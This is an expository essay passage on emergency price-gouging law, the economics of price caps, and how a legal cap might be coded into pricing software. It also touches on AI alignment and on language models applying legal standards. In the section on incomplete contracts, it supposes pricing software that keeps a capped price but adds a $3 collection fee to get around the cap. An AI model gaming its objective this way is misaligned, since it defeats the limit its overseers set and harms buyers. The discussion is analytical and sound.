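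*Greenberg v. Amazon* concerns a platform's responsibility under a much vaguer law. Five shoppers accused Amazon of raising prices during the pandemic, or letting third-party merchants raise them. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Order Certifying Questions to the Washington Supreme Court* (2023) describes the goods at issue as "a vast array of products". Washington has no price-gouging statute, so the shoppers relied on the state's Consumer Protection Act, which bans unfair business practices. The federal court asked the Washington Supreme Court whether that Act could cover price gouging.

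The state court answered in August 2024 that it could, in Justice Whitener's opinion in *Greenberg v. Amazon.com, Inc.* (2024). It declined to adopt a fixed threshold of 15% (Makings, 2024, *Washington Supreme Court weighs in on "price gouging"*). According to a press report on the Washington Courts site, seven justices thought the Act applied to the allegations, and five of them concluded that Amazon had violated it if the allegations were true. As in the Airbnb case, nobody had yet proved the allegations.

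The decision gives Amazon no percentage to program as a limit. The shoppers also allege that Amazon controlled its merchants' prices as well as its own. As evidence of that control, they could cite the hundreds of thousands of overpriced offers Amazon removed in 2020, much as Los Angeles cites Airbnb's power to turn off Smart Pricing.

Merchants who sell through Amazon can be liable for a price that they cannot adjust by state. In 2020 Kentucky's attorney general, Daniel Cameron, investigated Kentucky merchants over their Amazon prices, and a trade association, the Online Merchants Guild, sued to stop him. The Guild argued that because merchants had to set one national price on Amazon, Kentucky was in effect regulating prices in other states, which the US Constitution restricts. A district court found that this argument was likely to succeed and temporarily blocked enforcement.

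The federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit lifted that order in April 2021, in *Online Merchants Guild v. Cameron*. The court reasoned that Kentucky was applying its law to Kentucky merchants' sales to Kentucky buyers, and that any effect elsewhere resulted from how Amazon had chosen to structure its marketplace. The decision was preliminary, and the court held only that the Guild was unlikely to win. The Guild's argument has since become weaker, because in a 2023 case about pork the US Supreme Court rejected the idea that a state law is almost automatically invalid if it affects prices or business practices in other states.

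Suppose a merchant in Louisville normally sells a bottle of sanitiser for $10, and Kentucky's emergency limit is $11. The merchant would like to charge $14 in states with no emergency. If Amazon allows only one price, the merchant has to charge $11 everywhere or stop selling the sanitiser. Amazon could solve this by letting prices differ between states, but the merchant can't solve it by programming a repricer better.

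### Why the new algorithmic-pricing laws mostly don't apply

Several states passed laws on algorithmic pricing in 2025 and 2026, but most of these laws depend on the data an algorithm uses. Greenberg Traurig summarises the main ones:

| Law | What it covers | What it does | In force from |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, disclosure law | Prices set by an algorithm using a customer's personal data | Requires a notice beside the price | 10 November 2025 |
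| California, Assembly Bill 325 | Pricing tools that two or more parties use and that draw on competitors' data | Bans their use in agreements that restrain trade, and bans coercing others to adopt their prices | 1 January 2026 |
| Connecticut, rents | Rent-setting software that uses competitors' nonpublic data | Bans its use for homes | 1 January 2026 |
| Maryland, food | Higher prices for a particular customer, based on personal data | Bans them at large food shops and delivery services | 1 October 2026 |
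| Connecticut, surveillance pricing | Customised prices based on personal data | Bans them in shops and on delivery services, and generally requires a notice elsewhere online | 1 July 2027 |

A shop that triples the price of water for everyone in a flood doesn't trigger any of these laws, because its software needs only data on the shop's own sales and stock. Maryland's law bans "dynamic pricing" but defines the term as a personalised price, so the ban doesn't cover a surge that applies to everyone. The law also makes exceptions for certain differences in supply and demand. New York's law defines dynamic pricing more broadly, as any pricing that "fluctuates dependent on conditions", but requires a notice only if the algorithm also uses personal data.

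Some laws on pricing technology could also affect prices in an emergency. Smart Pricing serves many competing hosts, so if it uses data about their rivals, it could be a common pricing algorithm under California's law. A plaintiff would still have to prove an unlawful agreement or coercion, whether or not there was an emergency. Connecticut's ban on rent-setting software could prevent some increases after a storm because landlords can't use the software at all. New Jersey will pause new installations of electronic shelf labels for a year from February 2027, which may slow price changes in some shops during that year's hurricane season.

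It is less clear whether New York's disclosure law covers ride-hailing. The law, as published in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 349-A*, exempts location data that a company uses "solely to calculate the fare based on mileage and trip duration". A surge multiplier also depends on how busy the pickup area is, so it may not qualify for the exemption. If the law does apply, it only requires a notice that an algorithm set the price using personal data. A company could charge four times the usual fare during an attack and still comply with that law by displaying the notice.

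## Do emergency price limits help or harm buyers?

Many economists doubt that legal limits on prices in an emergency help buyers, although the cases against Airbnb and Amazon rest on the assumption that they do. The dispute matters to anyone who sets a pricing algorithm's goal. If limits help buyers, a seller has a reason to hold prices down even before a governor declares an emergency, or in a state with no price-gouging law, but if they hurt buyers, it has no reason to do more than the law requires.

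### What a high price is supposed to do

The standard argument against price limits is that high prices reserve scarce goods for the people who want them most, discourage hoarding and draw in new supply. Software can raise a price in minutes, but these effects take very different lengths of time.

A higher price rations scarce goods immediately. In the earlier lantern example, 100 people want one of the shop's 40 lanterns at $60, but only 40 do at $120. Kominers and Dworczak (2025), in *A Price Theory of Price Gouging*, quote the philosopher Matt Zwolinski, who argued in 2008 that if prices can't rise, sellers may run out before they reach the people with the most urgent need. This argument doesn't depend on new deliveries, so it applies to a price that changes within minutes. But it assumes that the people who would pay the most for a lantern also need it most.

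A high price can also quickly discourage hoarding. Kominers and Dworczak cite the example of an evacuated family that takes two hotel rooms at a capped rate but would have made do with one at a higher rate. However, a sudden increase affects only people who haven't bought yet, and shoppers who expect increases may stock up sooner.

Shops can instead limit how much each customer buys, as several American grocery chains did with meat in 2020 (Snail and Savio, 2020, *Price Gouging in a Time of Sea Change*). Such limits may not prevent a shortage. *Preparing for a pandemic*, a study of British shopping in March 2020, found that demand rose mainly because more households than usual bought storable goods, not because each household bought much more. A higher price would have put off some of those households, though not necessarily those that already had enough at home.

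New supply takes longest to arrive. A ride-hailing driver might arrive in fifteen minutes, but a pallet of lanterns takes a day or more. A price that triples at noon and falls back by evening is unlikely to bring in any lanterns that day. Shops could still stock more before a storm if they expect high prices, and Snail and Savio note that price limits weaken this incentive.

After a storm has begun, a cap can make a shop either less or more willing to restock, as Dinerstein, Lucas and colleagues (2025) show in *The Effects and Effectiveness of Emergency Price Controls During Natural Disasters*. The cap reduces what the shop earns on each new item, but it also leaves more customers waiting to buy one. Suppose the lantern shop faces hurricane demand of 160 − p, pays $20 per lantern and can order as many as it likes. A 10% cap on its usual price of $60 would be $66. This is how much restocking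 adds to its profit, before the cost of the trip:

| Lanterns in stock | No cap | $66 cap |
|---|---|---|
| None | $4,900 | $4,324 |
| 40 | $900 | $2,484 |

With 40 lanterns and no cap, the shop already makes $4,000 by charging $120, and it would have to lower the price to sell more. With the same stock, it makes a $2,000 restocking trip only if there is a cap. If its shelves are empty and the trip costs $4,500, a cap stops it from restocking. This example has only one shop. When many shops compete, one shop's delivery barely lowers the market price, so a cap is more likely to discourage restocking.

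### When a lower price raises welfare

Willingness to pay depends on wealth as well as need. The philosopher Jeremy Snyder made this objection to Zwolinski, arguing that higher prices preserve supplies but give the wealthiest people the best access to them. Kominers and Dworczak build the objection into their definition of price gouging, which they say occurs when lowering the price from the market-clearing level, where supply equals demand, would raise total welfare.

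Their test compares what a small price cut transfers to buyers with what it wastes. A cut raises welfare if

S(λₛ − λ_b) + ((εₛ + ε_d)/p) × G < 0.

S is the number of units sold and p is the price. The two λ terms are the average value of an extra dollar to sellers and to buyers. This value is higher for people with less money. The ε terms measure how strongly supply and demand respond to price, and G is the total welfare buyers gain from their purchases. The first part is negative when buyers need the money more than sellers do. The second part is the loss from some goods now going to people who value them less.

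In the lantern shop, cutting the price from $120 to $119 costs the owner $40. Now 41 people want the 40 lanterns. If each has an equal chance of getting one, buyers as a group gain only $20, because a lantern may go to someone who barely wanted it at that price. The cut therefore raises welfare only if a dollar is worth more than twice as much to the buyers as to the owner. That is plausible when poor customers buy from a large chain, but less so when a family-run shop's customers earn about as much as its owners.

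Kominers and Dworczak conclude that gouging is more likely when supply and demand respond little to price, sellers are richer than buyers, the price is far above cost, and poor people still need the good. The first hours of a disaster often fit this description. As deliveries resume, the same high price may no longer be gouging because it now affects how much of the good arrives.

The definition doesn't imply that a price cap is the best remedy. If a cap lowers the price of hand sanitiser from $50 to $40, rich buyers save $10 and people who can't afford $40 gain nothing. Kominers and Dworczak assume that every willing buyer has an equal chance of getting the product, but people with a car, free time or good connections often get there first. They think the best scheme usually combines a cheap, rationed option with one at the market price. Software could sell each household one lantern at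 $60 and any others at $120, but the $120 price would break a 10% cap.

### What people consider fair

In 1986, Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler reported a telephone survey about a hardware store that raises the price of snow shovels from $15 to $20 during a snowstorm. *Price Gouging and the COVID-19 Crisis* (Salinger, 2020) reports that 82% of respondents called this unfair. People were more accepting when a seller's own costs had risen, and most cost defences make the same distinction.

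Later surveys suggest that these views are less rigid than the 82% implies. Elias, Lacetera and Macis (2022), in *Is the Price Right?*, surveyed 7,612 Americans and Canadians. Most disapproved of unregulated price surges, but they were more accepting when the survey pointed out the economic trade-offs. Buccafusco, Hemel and Talley (2023), in *The Price of Fairness*, found that people tolerate larger increases than most state laws allow, especially when the seller apologises or gives a public-spirited reason. When software raises a price, buyers usually see no apology or reason.

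However, Fessenden of the Richmond Fed reports broad support for price-gouging laws even among consumers who know that price caps can cause shortages. Kominers and Dworczak also describe an experiment in which many participants were willing to pay to report sellers whose mask and sanitiser prices they considered unfair.

### Woodcock's antitrust argument

Woodcock (2020), in *Toward a Per Se Rule Against Price Gouging*, argues that surge pricing should be illegal under US antitrust law in all markets, whether or not an emergency has been declared. A per se rule would let courts condemn the practice as they do price fixing, without weighing its benefits in each case.

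When demand jumps unexpectedly, a seller briefly gains the power to raise its price because no rival can supply more. Woodcock reasons that the increase can't be needed to cover costs, since the old price already covered them and the seller hasn't yet had to buy anything new. A violation of US antitrust law normally also requires conduct that harms competition, and a high price alone doesn't count. Woodcock argues that the software's rapid repricing is such conduct. A shop that took a day or a week to change its labels kept charging the competitive price for part of the shortage, but an algorithm raises the price almost immediately.

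This argument is ingenious but a stretch, because faster repricing doesn't stop a rival from selling anything. Woodcock replies that price fixing, too, often just strengthens an existing lapse in competition. But price fixing involves an agreement between rivals, while a surge algorithm may involve only one firm. His narrower rule would also, oddly, stop a supermarket's software from raising the price of eggs during a run on them but let the manager raise it by hand.

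A per se rule is also hard to justify if the practice sometimes helps buyers. Woodcock says buyers as a group almost always do better when a shop keeps its old price and sells out. This is true in the lantern shop if everyone who wants a lantern has an equal chance of getting one. Buyers then gain $2,000 in total at $60 and $800 at $120.

In a footnote, though, Woodcock gives a counterexample with two units of a good and three buyers, who value it at $100, $3 and $2. At a price of $3, the buyers gain $97 in total. At the old price of $1, they gain $101, $100 or $3, depending on who is last in line and gets nothing. If each order is equally likely, they gain $68 on average, so the higher price is better for buyers. Emergencies may well produce demand like this, for example when one person needs a generator for medical equipment and others want one to power a television.

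Woodcock also denies that high prices are necessary to attract supply, because other sellers can tell from an empty shelf that they could charge a little more than the old price. The suppliers with the lowest costs would then come first, which is good for buyers. But sellers can't tell from an empty shelf whether anyone would pay $120, so a supplier with costs of $100 may stay away. He adds that online ordering has almost eliminated the time buyers lose waiting in line, though this is less true after a storm has cut off power and phones.

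Woodcock's broader proposal would ban all price gouging, with or without software. He accepts that this would make it illegal to sell a house above the asking price after a bidding war, or to profit from shares when demand for them surges. He welcomes this as a move towards a more equal economy, but many people would see it as a reason to reject the rule.

### Chazy Hardware's generators

Woodcock's rule would let sellers charge more for new stock. Under New York's law, Chazy Hardware, the store that fetched generators from Vermont after the 1998 ice storm, had much less freedom to raise its prices. The ruling, reproduced in FindLaw's *People v. Chazy Hardware, Inc*, depended heavily on how the court divided the costs.

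The store bought 34 generators of a smaller model at $533 each and 20 of a larger one at $656. On Saturday it took orders at $780 and $890. On Sunday it collected the generators and raised the price of the last 15 to $1,190. It said it could not otherwise recover $5,065 in extra costs for opening on a Sunday, fetching the generators and servicing them.

Dividing that sum among the 15 Sunday buyers would add about $338 to each price. The court divided it among all 54 generators, which added only $94. With the store's usual 28% markup, the smaller model then came to $777, $3 less than its Saturday price. The larger model came to $934, $44 more than its Saturday price. The court ruled that $1,190 was unconscionably excessive. It ordered the store to refund what buyers had paid above Saturday's prices and to pay a $1,500 penalty, though the judge called the store's effort to help "commendable".

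The store had a reason to charge its Sunday customers more, because it had already agreed on prices with its Saturday customers. But the truck had to go to Vermont for the Saturday orders anyway, so the last 15 generators probably added little to the trip's cost. The Sunday increase also brought in $6,040, nearly $1,000 more than the extra costs the store claimed.

The R Street Institute argues that under New York's approach the store would probably not have sent its truck out. The figures in the ruling don't quite support this. After the refunds and the penalty, the store would still have been at least $2,900 ahead, with four unsold generators in stock. But legal fees could easily have used that up. A seller who can't predict how a court will divide its costs may also decide not to make the trip. R Street also says every other store in town did nothing, but the court had statements from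 other businesses in the county that sold generators during the storm.

After the same storm, a seller in Watertown charged $1,200 for generators when other local shops charged less than half as much, according to FindLaw's *People v. Beach Boys Equipment Co., Inc*. That was only $10 more than Chazy's price, but the evidence against the Watertown seller was much simpler. Anyone could compare its price with its rivals', while the Chazy case required deciding how to divide the cost of a trip.

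New York has since reworded its cost defence, but the defence may still not cover this kind of effort. The Knowledge Problem blog post *New York State Also Moves Quickly on Price Gougers* points out that the law excuses costs "not within its control". A manager who pays for overtime or sends a truck to another state has chosen to incur those costs. The 2026 rules count labor and distribution as legitimate costs, which may help a future store in Chazy's position.

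### What the laws have done in practice

The most extensive data suggest that the laws have had little effect on shop prices. Dinerstein and colleagues used weekly sales from more than 60,000 American stores to study hurricanes, severe storms and snowstorms. Sales of durable supplies such as batteries, bottled water and flashlights rose by 24% to 88%. More stores also went a week without selling any of a given product, especially milk, bread and eggs, probably because they had run out. For most products, the team could rule out an average price increase of more than 1%.

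A few stores raised prices steeply. A disaster increased the chance of a 50% rise in the price of flashlights by 3.5 percentage points. Costs are unlikely to explain such increases, because local wholesale prices didn't change and trucking prices rose by only 5 to 6%. But large increases were about as common in states with price-gouging laws as in states without them. Dinerstein and colleagues also looked for legal action against retailers and found none, so they conclude that states rarely enforce these laws. (Chazy Hardware is an exception, but its case predates their sales data.)

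The study therefore can't show what a strictly enforced cap would do, and the team hasn't yet estimated the model it designed to answer that question. An hour-long spike also wouldn't be visible in weekly prices. A cap built into pricing software would be close to strict enforcement because it would apply to every sale, so past experience with the laws is a poor guide to its effects.

Research on fuel also finds little gouging, but possible shortages. *Hurricanes and Gasoline Price Gouging* (Beatty, Lade and Shimshack, 2020) analysed more than 4.7 million daily prices from stations in Florida and Louisiana between 2004 and 2008. Margins fell by about 3 cents a gallon after a hurricane made landfall nearby. The number of stations that reported a sale fell by about 40% on the day of landfall, or 25% after adjusting for traffic, power cuts, weather and disaster declarations. In some estimates,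 it stayed below normal for more than a week.

Beatty and colleagues consider this consistent with shortages caused by price limits, but flooded roads and late tankers could also explain it. Both states had price-gouging laws, so the study has no comparison with hurricanes in states without them. The data came from fleet payment cards, so a station would be missing from the records on any day when no fleet driver bought fuel there.

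A price-gouging law can also take effect too late to matter. Wright, Placid and Allen found in *Price Gouging In A Hurricane* that gasoline prices in Florida and Georgia rose and levelled off well before the emergency declarations for Hurricane Irma in 2017, so Georgia's baseline price would already have included the rise.

Stronger claims of harm come from the pandemic. In *Learning to Hoard*, Chakraborti and Roberts (2021) compared Google Shopping searches in states with price-gouging rules and in the eight states that had none, before and after the rules took effect. In states whose laws predated the pandemic, searches for hand sanitiser rose by about 60% more than in the comparison states, or 39% more after adjusting for cases, deaths, travel and lockdowns. Searches for webcams, which were also in demand but not covered by the laws, did not differ significantly.

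The increases in searches were smaller where the rules were new. Chakraborti and Roberts suggest that people in the other states had learned from past emergencies to expect shortages and stock up. The difference is too uncertain to establish this. Without the adjustments, the estimates for sanitiser are 60% and 48%, and their margins of error overlap almost completely. Searches also don't show what people bought or whether shops had run out.

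*How Price-Gouging Regulation Undermined COVID-19 Mitigation*, also by Chakraborti and Roberts (2021), used phone locations to measure shoppers' contacts with other people in shops and other commercial places. Contacts rose after price-gouging rules took effect, though less among the richest quarter of people. Chakraborti and Roberts think shortages sent people from shop to shop. They estimate that in the average state with active rules, the extra contacts led to at least 12 more COVID-19 deaths a day about 25 days later.

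That estimate deserves a lot of caution. The study didn't measure stock in shops, so it can't confirm that shortages caused the extra contacts. The eight comparison states, which include Wyoming and the Dakotas, were less densely populated on average and had fewer cases. Statistical adjustments may not remove all the effects of these differences. A later version used county data and, according to the Cato Institute's *How Price-Gouging Regulation Undermined COVID-19 Mitigation*, found that the increase in contacts more than offset the reduction from stay-at-home orders. It would be surprising if rarely enforced price rules had a larger effect than those orders, although enforcement was probably stricter in 2020 than after an ordinary storm.

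Price limits can also cause shortages when sellers fear prosecution for increases the law allows. R Street cites research which found that grocers froze egg prices during the pandemic while wholesale costs soared, and that some left their shelves empty. It also cites a 2009 South Carolina survey in which some fuel retailers said they had closed after hurricanes rather than buy more expensive fuel and risk prosecution. Many state laws let sellers pass on such costs, so clearer cost rules might have prevented some of these shortages without removing the limits.

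### Facts and values

Better data could settle some of this dispute. If a supermarket chain set a strict price cap in the software of half its stores, researchers could compare restocking, empty shelves and purchases per household after the next storm. The results might well differ between a two-day storm and a long emergency. Snail and Savio note that California's pandemic limits were due to last from February 2020 to March 2021, which is long enough for new suppliers to enter a market if prices make it worthwhile.

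Even perfect data on supply would not show who should get the last lantern. Zwolinski would sell it to the person who will pay the most, while Woodcock would sell it to the first person in line. Kominers and Dworczak would weigh each buyer's need and income, which requires a judgment about how much more a dollar matters to a poor person than to a rich one. People can also reasonably disagree about whether to accept shortages today so that shops stock more before the next storm, and about whether a seller's windfall is wrong even if nobody goes without.

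A learned pricing policy can't make these judgments from sales data. If one customer pays $120 for a lantern and another leaves rather than pay $70, the records don't show whether the first needed it more or had more money. More sales data would improve the software's estimate of what people will pay, but someone would still have to decide how much weight to give the customer who left.

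## Can the legal limit be written as code before an emergency?

A seller can leave that decision to the legislature and program its software to stay within the law. The software then needs a function that takes an item, a place and a time, and returns the highest lawful price. California's statute is a good one to try, because its limit is a percentage and it includes fairly detailed rules for calculating it.

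### California's cap in pseudocode

This version covers ordinary goods such as food, water and batteries. Hotels, rented homes and repair work have their own rules.

```
highest_lawful_price(item, place, now):
    limits = empty list
    for each declaration D:
        if now is between D.start and D.end
           and D covers place
           and D covers item:

            old_price = price_history(item, D.baseline_date)
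            if old_price was a temporary discount:
                old_price = usual_price(item)

            if old_price exists:
                limit = 1.10 × old_price
                if a supplier's increase caused ours:
                    limit = the larger of limit and
                            1.10 × (cost_now(item) + usual_markup(item))
            else:
                limit = 1.50 × cost_now(item)

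            add limit to limits
    return the smallest of limits, or "no limit" if there are none
```

A programmer could write most of this in an afternoon, but the seller can't fill in every part before an emergency:

| Part of the function | When the seller can know it |
|---|---|
| The 10% and 50% multipliers, and the default period of 30 days | In advance |
| Past prices, usual markups, and which prices were discounts | In advance |
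| The start date, the declared area and the baseline date | Only after the declaration |
| The end date | Only after the declaration, and officials may extend it |
| New supplier costs | Only after the declaration |
| Whether the law reaches a place outside the declared area | Judgement |
| Whether it covers an item that it doesn't name | Judgement |
| Whether a supplier's increase caused the seller's | Judgement |

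The function returns the smallest limit because several declarations can apply at once. Suppose the governor declares an emergency on 1 March, when a case of water sells for $5.60, and the county declares another on 20 March, when the price has reached $6.10. The limits are $6.16 and $6.71. The second is higher because its baseline already includes most of the increase allowed under the first. The shop can charge up to $6.16 until the governor's protections end on 31 March, and then up to $6.71 until the county's end on 19 April.

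Overlaps like this are common. California had several overlapping protections in 2020, according to a list from the law firm Proskauer. Those for Butte, Los Angeles and Ventura counties ran until the end of the year. Protections for clean-up and repair work ended on 9 April in Riverside and on 25 April statewide, while the coronavirus limits on goods were due to last until 4 September. Local law can also apply. Los Angeles County's consumer affairs department (DCBA) enforces a county code on rents alongside the state statute and lists fines of $10,000 to $30,000.

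### Dates and places that officials supply

The function needs a complete list of declarations, which California doesn't publish. The closest substitute is an Office of Emergency Services web page that lists the counties, order and end date for each of the governor's protections. For local declarations, the California Attorney General's *FAQs on Price Gouging* advises contacting the city or county. The state has 58 counties and more than 480 cities, so a statewide retailer would have to build much of the list itself.

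End dates also change, sometimes at the last minute. The pandemic protections that began on 4 March 2020 would have ended after 30 days, on 3 April. According to Caseria, in *Amended California Price Gouging Law Closes Potential Loopholes*, the governor extended them that day to 4 September, and on 3 September to 4 March 2021. Software that lifted the cap automatically at midnight could have missed an order signed that afternoon. The limits don't continue just because the emergency does, so software can't infer the end date from the weather or the news. An extension may also allow specified prices above the usual cap, so an official can change the multiplier too.

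The order of 3 April 2020 set 4 February as the baseline date for food and consumer goods, so a seller that had been using its prices from just before 4 March now needed prices from two months back. The safe course is to store every price change permanently and note which prices were promotions. This costs very little, but a seller that starts after the declaration will have no record of the earlier prices it needs.

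### Judgement calls inside a numerical rule

According to the California Attorney General, the law also applies outside the declared area, anywhere in the state where the emergency has increased demand. If a fire in San Diego County sends residents to neighboring Imperial County, hotels there can't raise their rates by more than 10% to take advantage of the increased demand. Software could look for unusual bookings nearby, but a rush of evacuees may look much like a rush of trade fair visitors.

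A seller could avoid this problem by applying the cap throughout California, but that doesn't settle how to treat sales across state lines. The National Law Review's *Has California Imposed Nationwide Price Controls?* notes that the statute puts no geographic limit on the seller, the buyer or the sale. The article asks whether an Illinois supplier that raised its prices by 15% nationwide would break California law, and whether having one buyer in California would change the answer. A programmer has to define `place` before any court has done so.

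The list of goods is also open-ended. It includes tape, diapers and plywood, but the attorney general calls the listed items "just examples". A phone battery pack isn't on the list, although many people would want one in a power cut. Some definitions are narrower than they sound. The California Legislature's *California Assembly Bill AB380* (2025), which reprints the statute's definitions, describes transportation services as moving or storing property, so an ordinary taxi fare appears to fall outside the cap.

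The cost defence requires two judgements. The first is whether "markup" means a percentage or a dollar amount, which the statute doesn't specify. The earlier ceiling of $7.70 for a case of water treats the shop's usual markup as 40% of its cost. If the shop instead adds its usual $1.60 to the new $5 cost, the ceiling is $7.26. Under either reading, the price could rise by more than $1.60 when costs have risen by only $1. The second judgement is therefore whether the supplier caused the whole increase, which a court might not accept. The pseudocode includes the condition `if a supplier's increase caused ours`, but no formula can determine whether it is true.

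The rule for new products creates an accidental loophole. Suppose a shop buys an item for $4 and sells it for $4.20, so its emergency cap is $4.62. If someone deletes the listing and creates a new one, software that treats the item as new will calculate a cap of $6.00, which is 50% above cost. The shop therefore has to recognise the same goods under a different product number or pack size.

New York's 2026 rules have a different problem, because they compare a new product's price with the earlier price of a similar product. If a shop starts selling a water container after a flood, adding 10% to the price of a basic $13 container gives $14.30, while adding 10% to the price of a $22 camping model gives $24.20. Ryan sensibly advises sellers to choose a formula they can support with documents. A seller can write that formula before the emergency, but a court may still choose another comparison.

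### A baseline for prices that never stand still

All these calculations require an earlier price, but a dynamically priced service may have had hundreds of prices in the week before an emergency. In 2023 New York's attorney general proposed a baseline for such sellers, which Restaurant Dive described as the median price for the same good, at the same time of day and in the same area, over the preceding week.

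For example, a night shuttle that leaves once a day might normally charge $18, $19, $20, $21, $22 and $24 from Sunday to Friday, and $60 on Saturday because the bars are full. The median, or middle, fare is $21, so a limit 10% above it would be $23.10. The mean is $26.29, which gives a limit of $28.91. If an emergency began on Sunday just before the shuttle left, the last fare would be Saturday's $60, and a limit based on it would be $66, almost three times the limit based on the median.

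Other accounts of the proposal describe a different benchmark. The National Law Review's *Proposed New York Price Gouging Rules Expand Coverage and Provide Clarity* (2023) says the median would come from the same time "one week prior" to the disruption. Kelley Drye's *NY Attorney General Proposes Price Gouging Rules* describes it in much the same way. For the shuttle, that would be a single fare, and the limit would depend on which day the emergency began:

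| Baseline | Limit if the emergency begins on Sunday | Limit if it begins on Saturday |
|---|---|---|
| Median of the preceding seven fares | $23.10 | $23.10 |
| Mean of the preceding seven fares | $28.91 | $28.91 |
| Last fare before the emergency | $66.00 | $26.40 |
| Fare one week earlier | $19.80 | $66.00 |

The weekly median is the most stable of these, but it doesn't account for fares normally being higher on Saturdays. If the emergency begins on a Saturday, the usual $60 fare is far over the limit. Comparing Saturday with the previous Saturday solves that problem but makes the limit depend on one night's fare. A median of several previous Saturdays would be better than either, if the seller had kept enough fare history.

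The weekly median also resists manipulation up to a point. If a storm is forecast and the shuttle raises its fare to $60 on the last three nights before a Sunday emergency, the median is still $21. But forecasters often see a hurricane coming four days ahead, and if the shuttle charges $60 on the last four nights, the median rises to $60 and the limit to $66.

Under the 2023 proposal, a seller could also defend itself by showing that its average profit per unit was the same as a week before the disruption. This would have let fares vary from hour to hour, but software can't check compliance one sale at a time. Suppose a taxi firm normally earns $5 a ride and will sell 400 rides during the disruption. If it earns $7 on each of the first 100, it has to average $4.33 on the other 300 to end at $5, but it can't calculate that figure in advance because it doesn't know how many rides it will sell.

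It is uncertain whether the median benchmark is now law. The R Street Institute criticised section 600.5 of the February 2025 draft for using median prices "even for sellers that use dynamic pricing", so the benchmark was still in that draft. Ryan's summary of the rules that the attorney general finalised in January 2026 doesn't mention dynamic pricing, but a law firm's summary can easily leave out a provision, so the benchmark may have been kept. A programmer should work from section 600.5 of the final rules, not from accounts of the drafts.

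### Rules and standards

Legal scholars distinguish between a rule, such as a speed limit of 55 miles an hour, and a standard, such as a ban on driving at an excessive speed. Louis Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) bases the distinction on when the law is given its content. The legislature decides most of a rule's content before people act, whereas a court decides a standard's content afterwards. A rule therefore takes more work to write but less to apply, which makes it the better choice for conduct that happens often in similar circumstances.

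California's 10% cap is mostly a rule, while New York's ban on "unconscionably excessive" prices is a standard. Under the New York statute, as reproduced by FindLaw, whether a price is unconscionably excessive is a question "of law for the court", so a judge decides it after the sale.

Kaplow's argument gives reasons for both a rule and a standard for pricing software. A shop that reprices 10,000 items every hour makes 240,000 decisions a day, too many for a lawyer to review individually, which favors a rule. But major emergencies are rare and differ from one another, and Kaplow would expect a standard to be worth its cost in those conditions. A fixed percentage also treats some cases badly. A 10% cap forbids raising the price of a cup of lemonade from 50 to 56 cents but allows raising the price of a generator from $2,000 to $2,190.

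*The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* (1986) describes how Marek Sergot, Robert Kowalski and colleagues turned a large part of the Act into code that could work out whether someone was a citizen. The code handled dates and parentage well, but it could not work out whether an applicant was of "good character". "Gross disparity" presents a similar difficulty, because a program can calculate a price increase but can't tell whether it is gross.

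Anthony Casey and Anthony Niblett predicted in *The Death of Rules and Standards* (2017) that prediction technology would remove the need to choose between rules and standards. A legislature would state a broad aim, and software would turn it into specific instructions for each situation, such as a speed limit that changes with the weather. For price gouging, the state might publish a maximum price for a case of water in each county every morning, which would be convenient for sellers. But software that predicts what courts would decide has to learn from past decisions, and New York has few of them. R Street reports that only 15 of the more than 3,000 complaints the attorney general received in late 2005 led to formal charges.

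### What the specification leaves out

Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield, in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2019), compare the goal a designer gives a machine with a contract. No contract can cover everything, because the parties can't foresee every situation or describe all the ones they do foresee. Contracts between people still work fairly well, because courts, customs and common sense fill the gaps. In the paper's example, a person hired to carry boxes across a room will walk around a vase without being told to, but a robot rewarded only for moving boxes may knock it over.

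"Maximise profit, but never charge more than the cap" is an incomplete contract of this kind. If the software also controls fees, it could keep a case of water at the lawful $6.16 and add a $3 charge for same-day collection. A shop assistant told to keep prices down in a flood would probably see that this charge defeats the purpose. Nothing in the software's instructions rules it out unless they define the price as everything the customer pays.

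New York's 2026 rules close a few of these gaps by listing conduct that counts as unfair leverage. According to Ryan, the list includes obscuring the total price of an essential product and refusing to honour a price already agreed. A programmer can code for both by capping the total and fixing the price of every accepted order. The list also includes exploiting customers' lack of alternatives, which is much harder to code for because a profit-maximising algorithm does this whenever rivals sell out.

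According to The National Law Review, California's rule for goods makes no exception for price increases that the parties agreed on before the emergency, although the rule for housing does. If a wholesaler's existing contract raises the price of batteries by 15% on 1 February and the governor declares an emergency on 20 January, the contract and the statute may require different prices. The programmer has to choose which one the software follows, preferably with a lawyer's advice.

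Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that machines will need some way to draw on the social and legal rules that fill the gaps in human contracts. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues take up the legal part of that idea in *Law-Following AI* (2025), arguing that designers should build AI agents to refuse illegal actions even when the person instructing them would benefit. A pricing agent built this way would refuse its owner's request to post an illegal price, but it would first have to recognise that the price was illegal.

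### Could a language model apply a standard?

Language models are already suited to some of the work of applying the statute. A model could extract the dates, area and goods from a county's emergency order, or sort a catalogue of 10,000 items into those the law clearly covers, those it clearly doesn't, and doubtful ones for a person to check. *LegalBench* (2023), by Neel Guha and colleagues, tests models on 162 legal tasks, many of them similarly narrow classifications, such as whether a piece of evidence is hearsay. Performance varied considerably between tasks and models, so a seller would need to test its model on its own catalogue.

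Deciding whether a price is unconscionable is a different kind of task, and the evidence on it is indirect. Eric Posner and Shivam Saran's *Judge AI* (2025) gave GPT-4o a simulated appeal in a war crimes case that researchers had earlier given to 31 US federal judges. The experiment varied whether the defendant was sympathetic and whether precedent supported the lower court's decision. Precedent strongly affected the model's decisions and sympathy did not, while the judges showed the opposite pattern. Such a model might follow the Quality King decision well but be poor at predicting how a judge would rule on a hardware store whose owner had driven through an ice storm to fetch generators.

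Yonathan Arbel's *The Silicon Reasonable Person* (2025) is more encouraging. Arbel compared models with people on questions of reasonableness and found that some models reproduced the pattern of human judgements, including where it departs from economic theory. This matters for price gouging because many people judge a price increase by the seller's reasons as well as its size. But a legal standard doesn't always match public opinion, and agreement with the average person is weak evidence of how a model would handle the hard cases that reach a court.

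Both experiments used older models, and current ones may do better. Nobody seems to have tested a language model on decided price-gouging cases. A useful test would change the facts of real cases, because a model may have memorized the original outcomes. For example, researchers could vary how much of the cost of the Vermont trip Chazy Hardware passed on to its Sunday customers and find the price at which the model's answer changed. They could then reword each question to see whether that price stayed the same. If it moved between $900 and $1,200 depending on the phrasing, a seller couldn't rely on the model.

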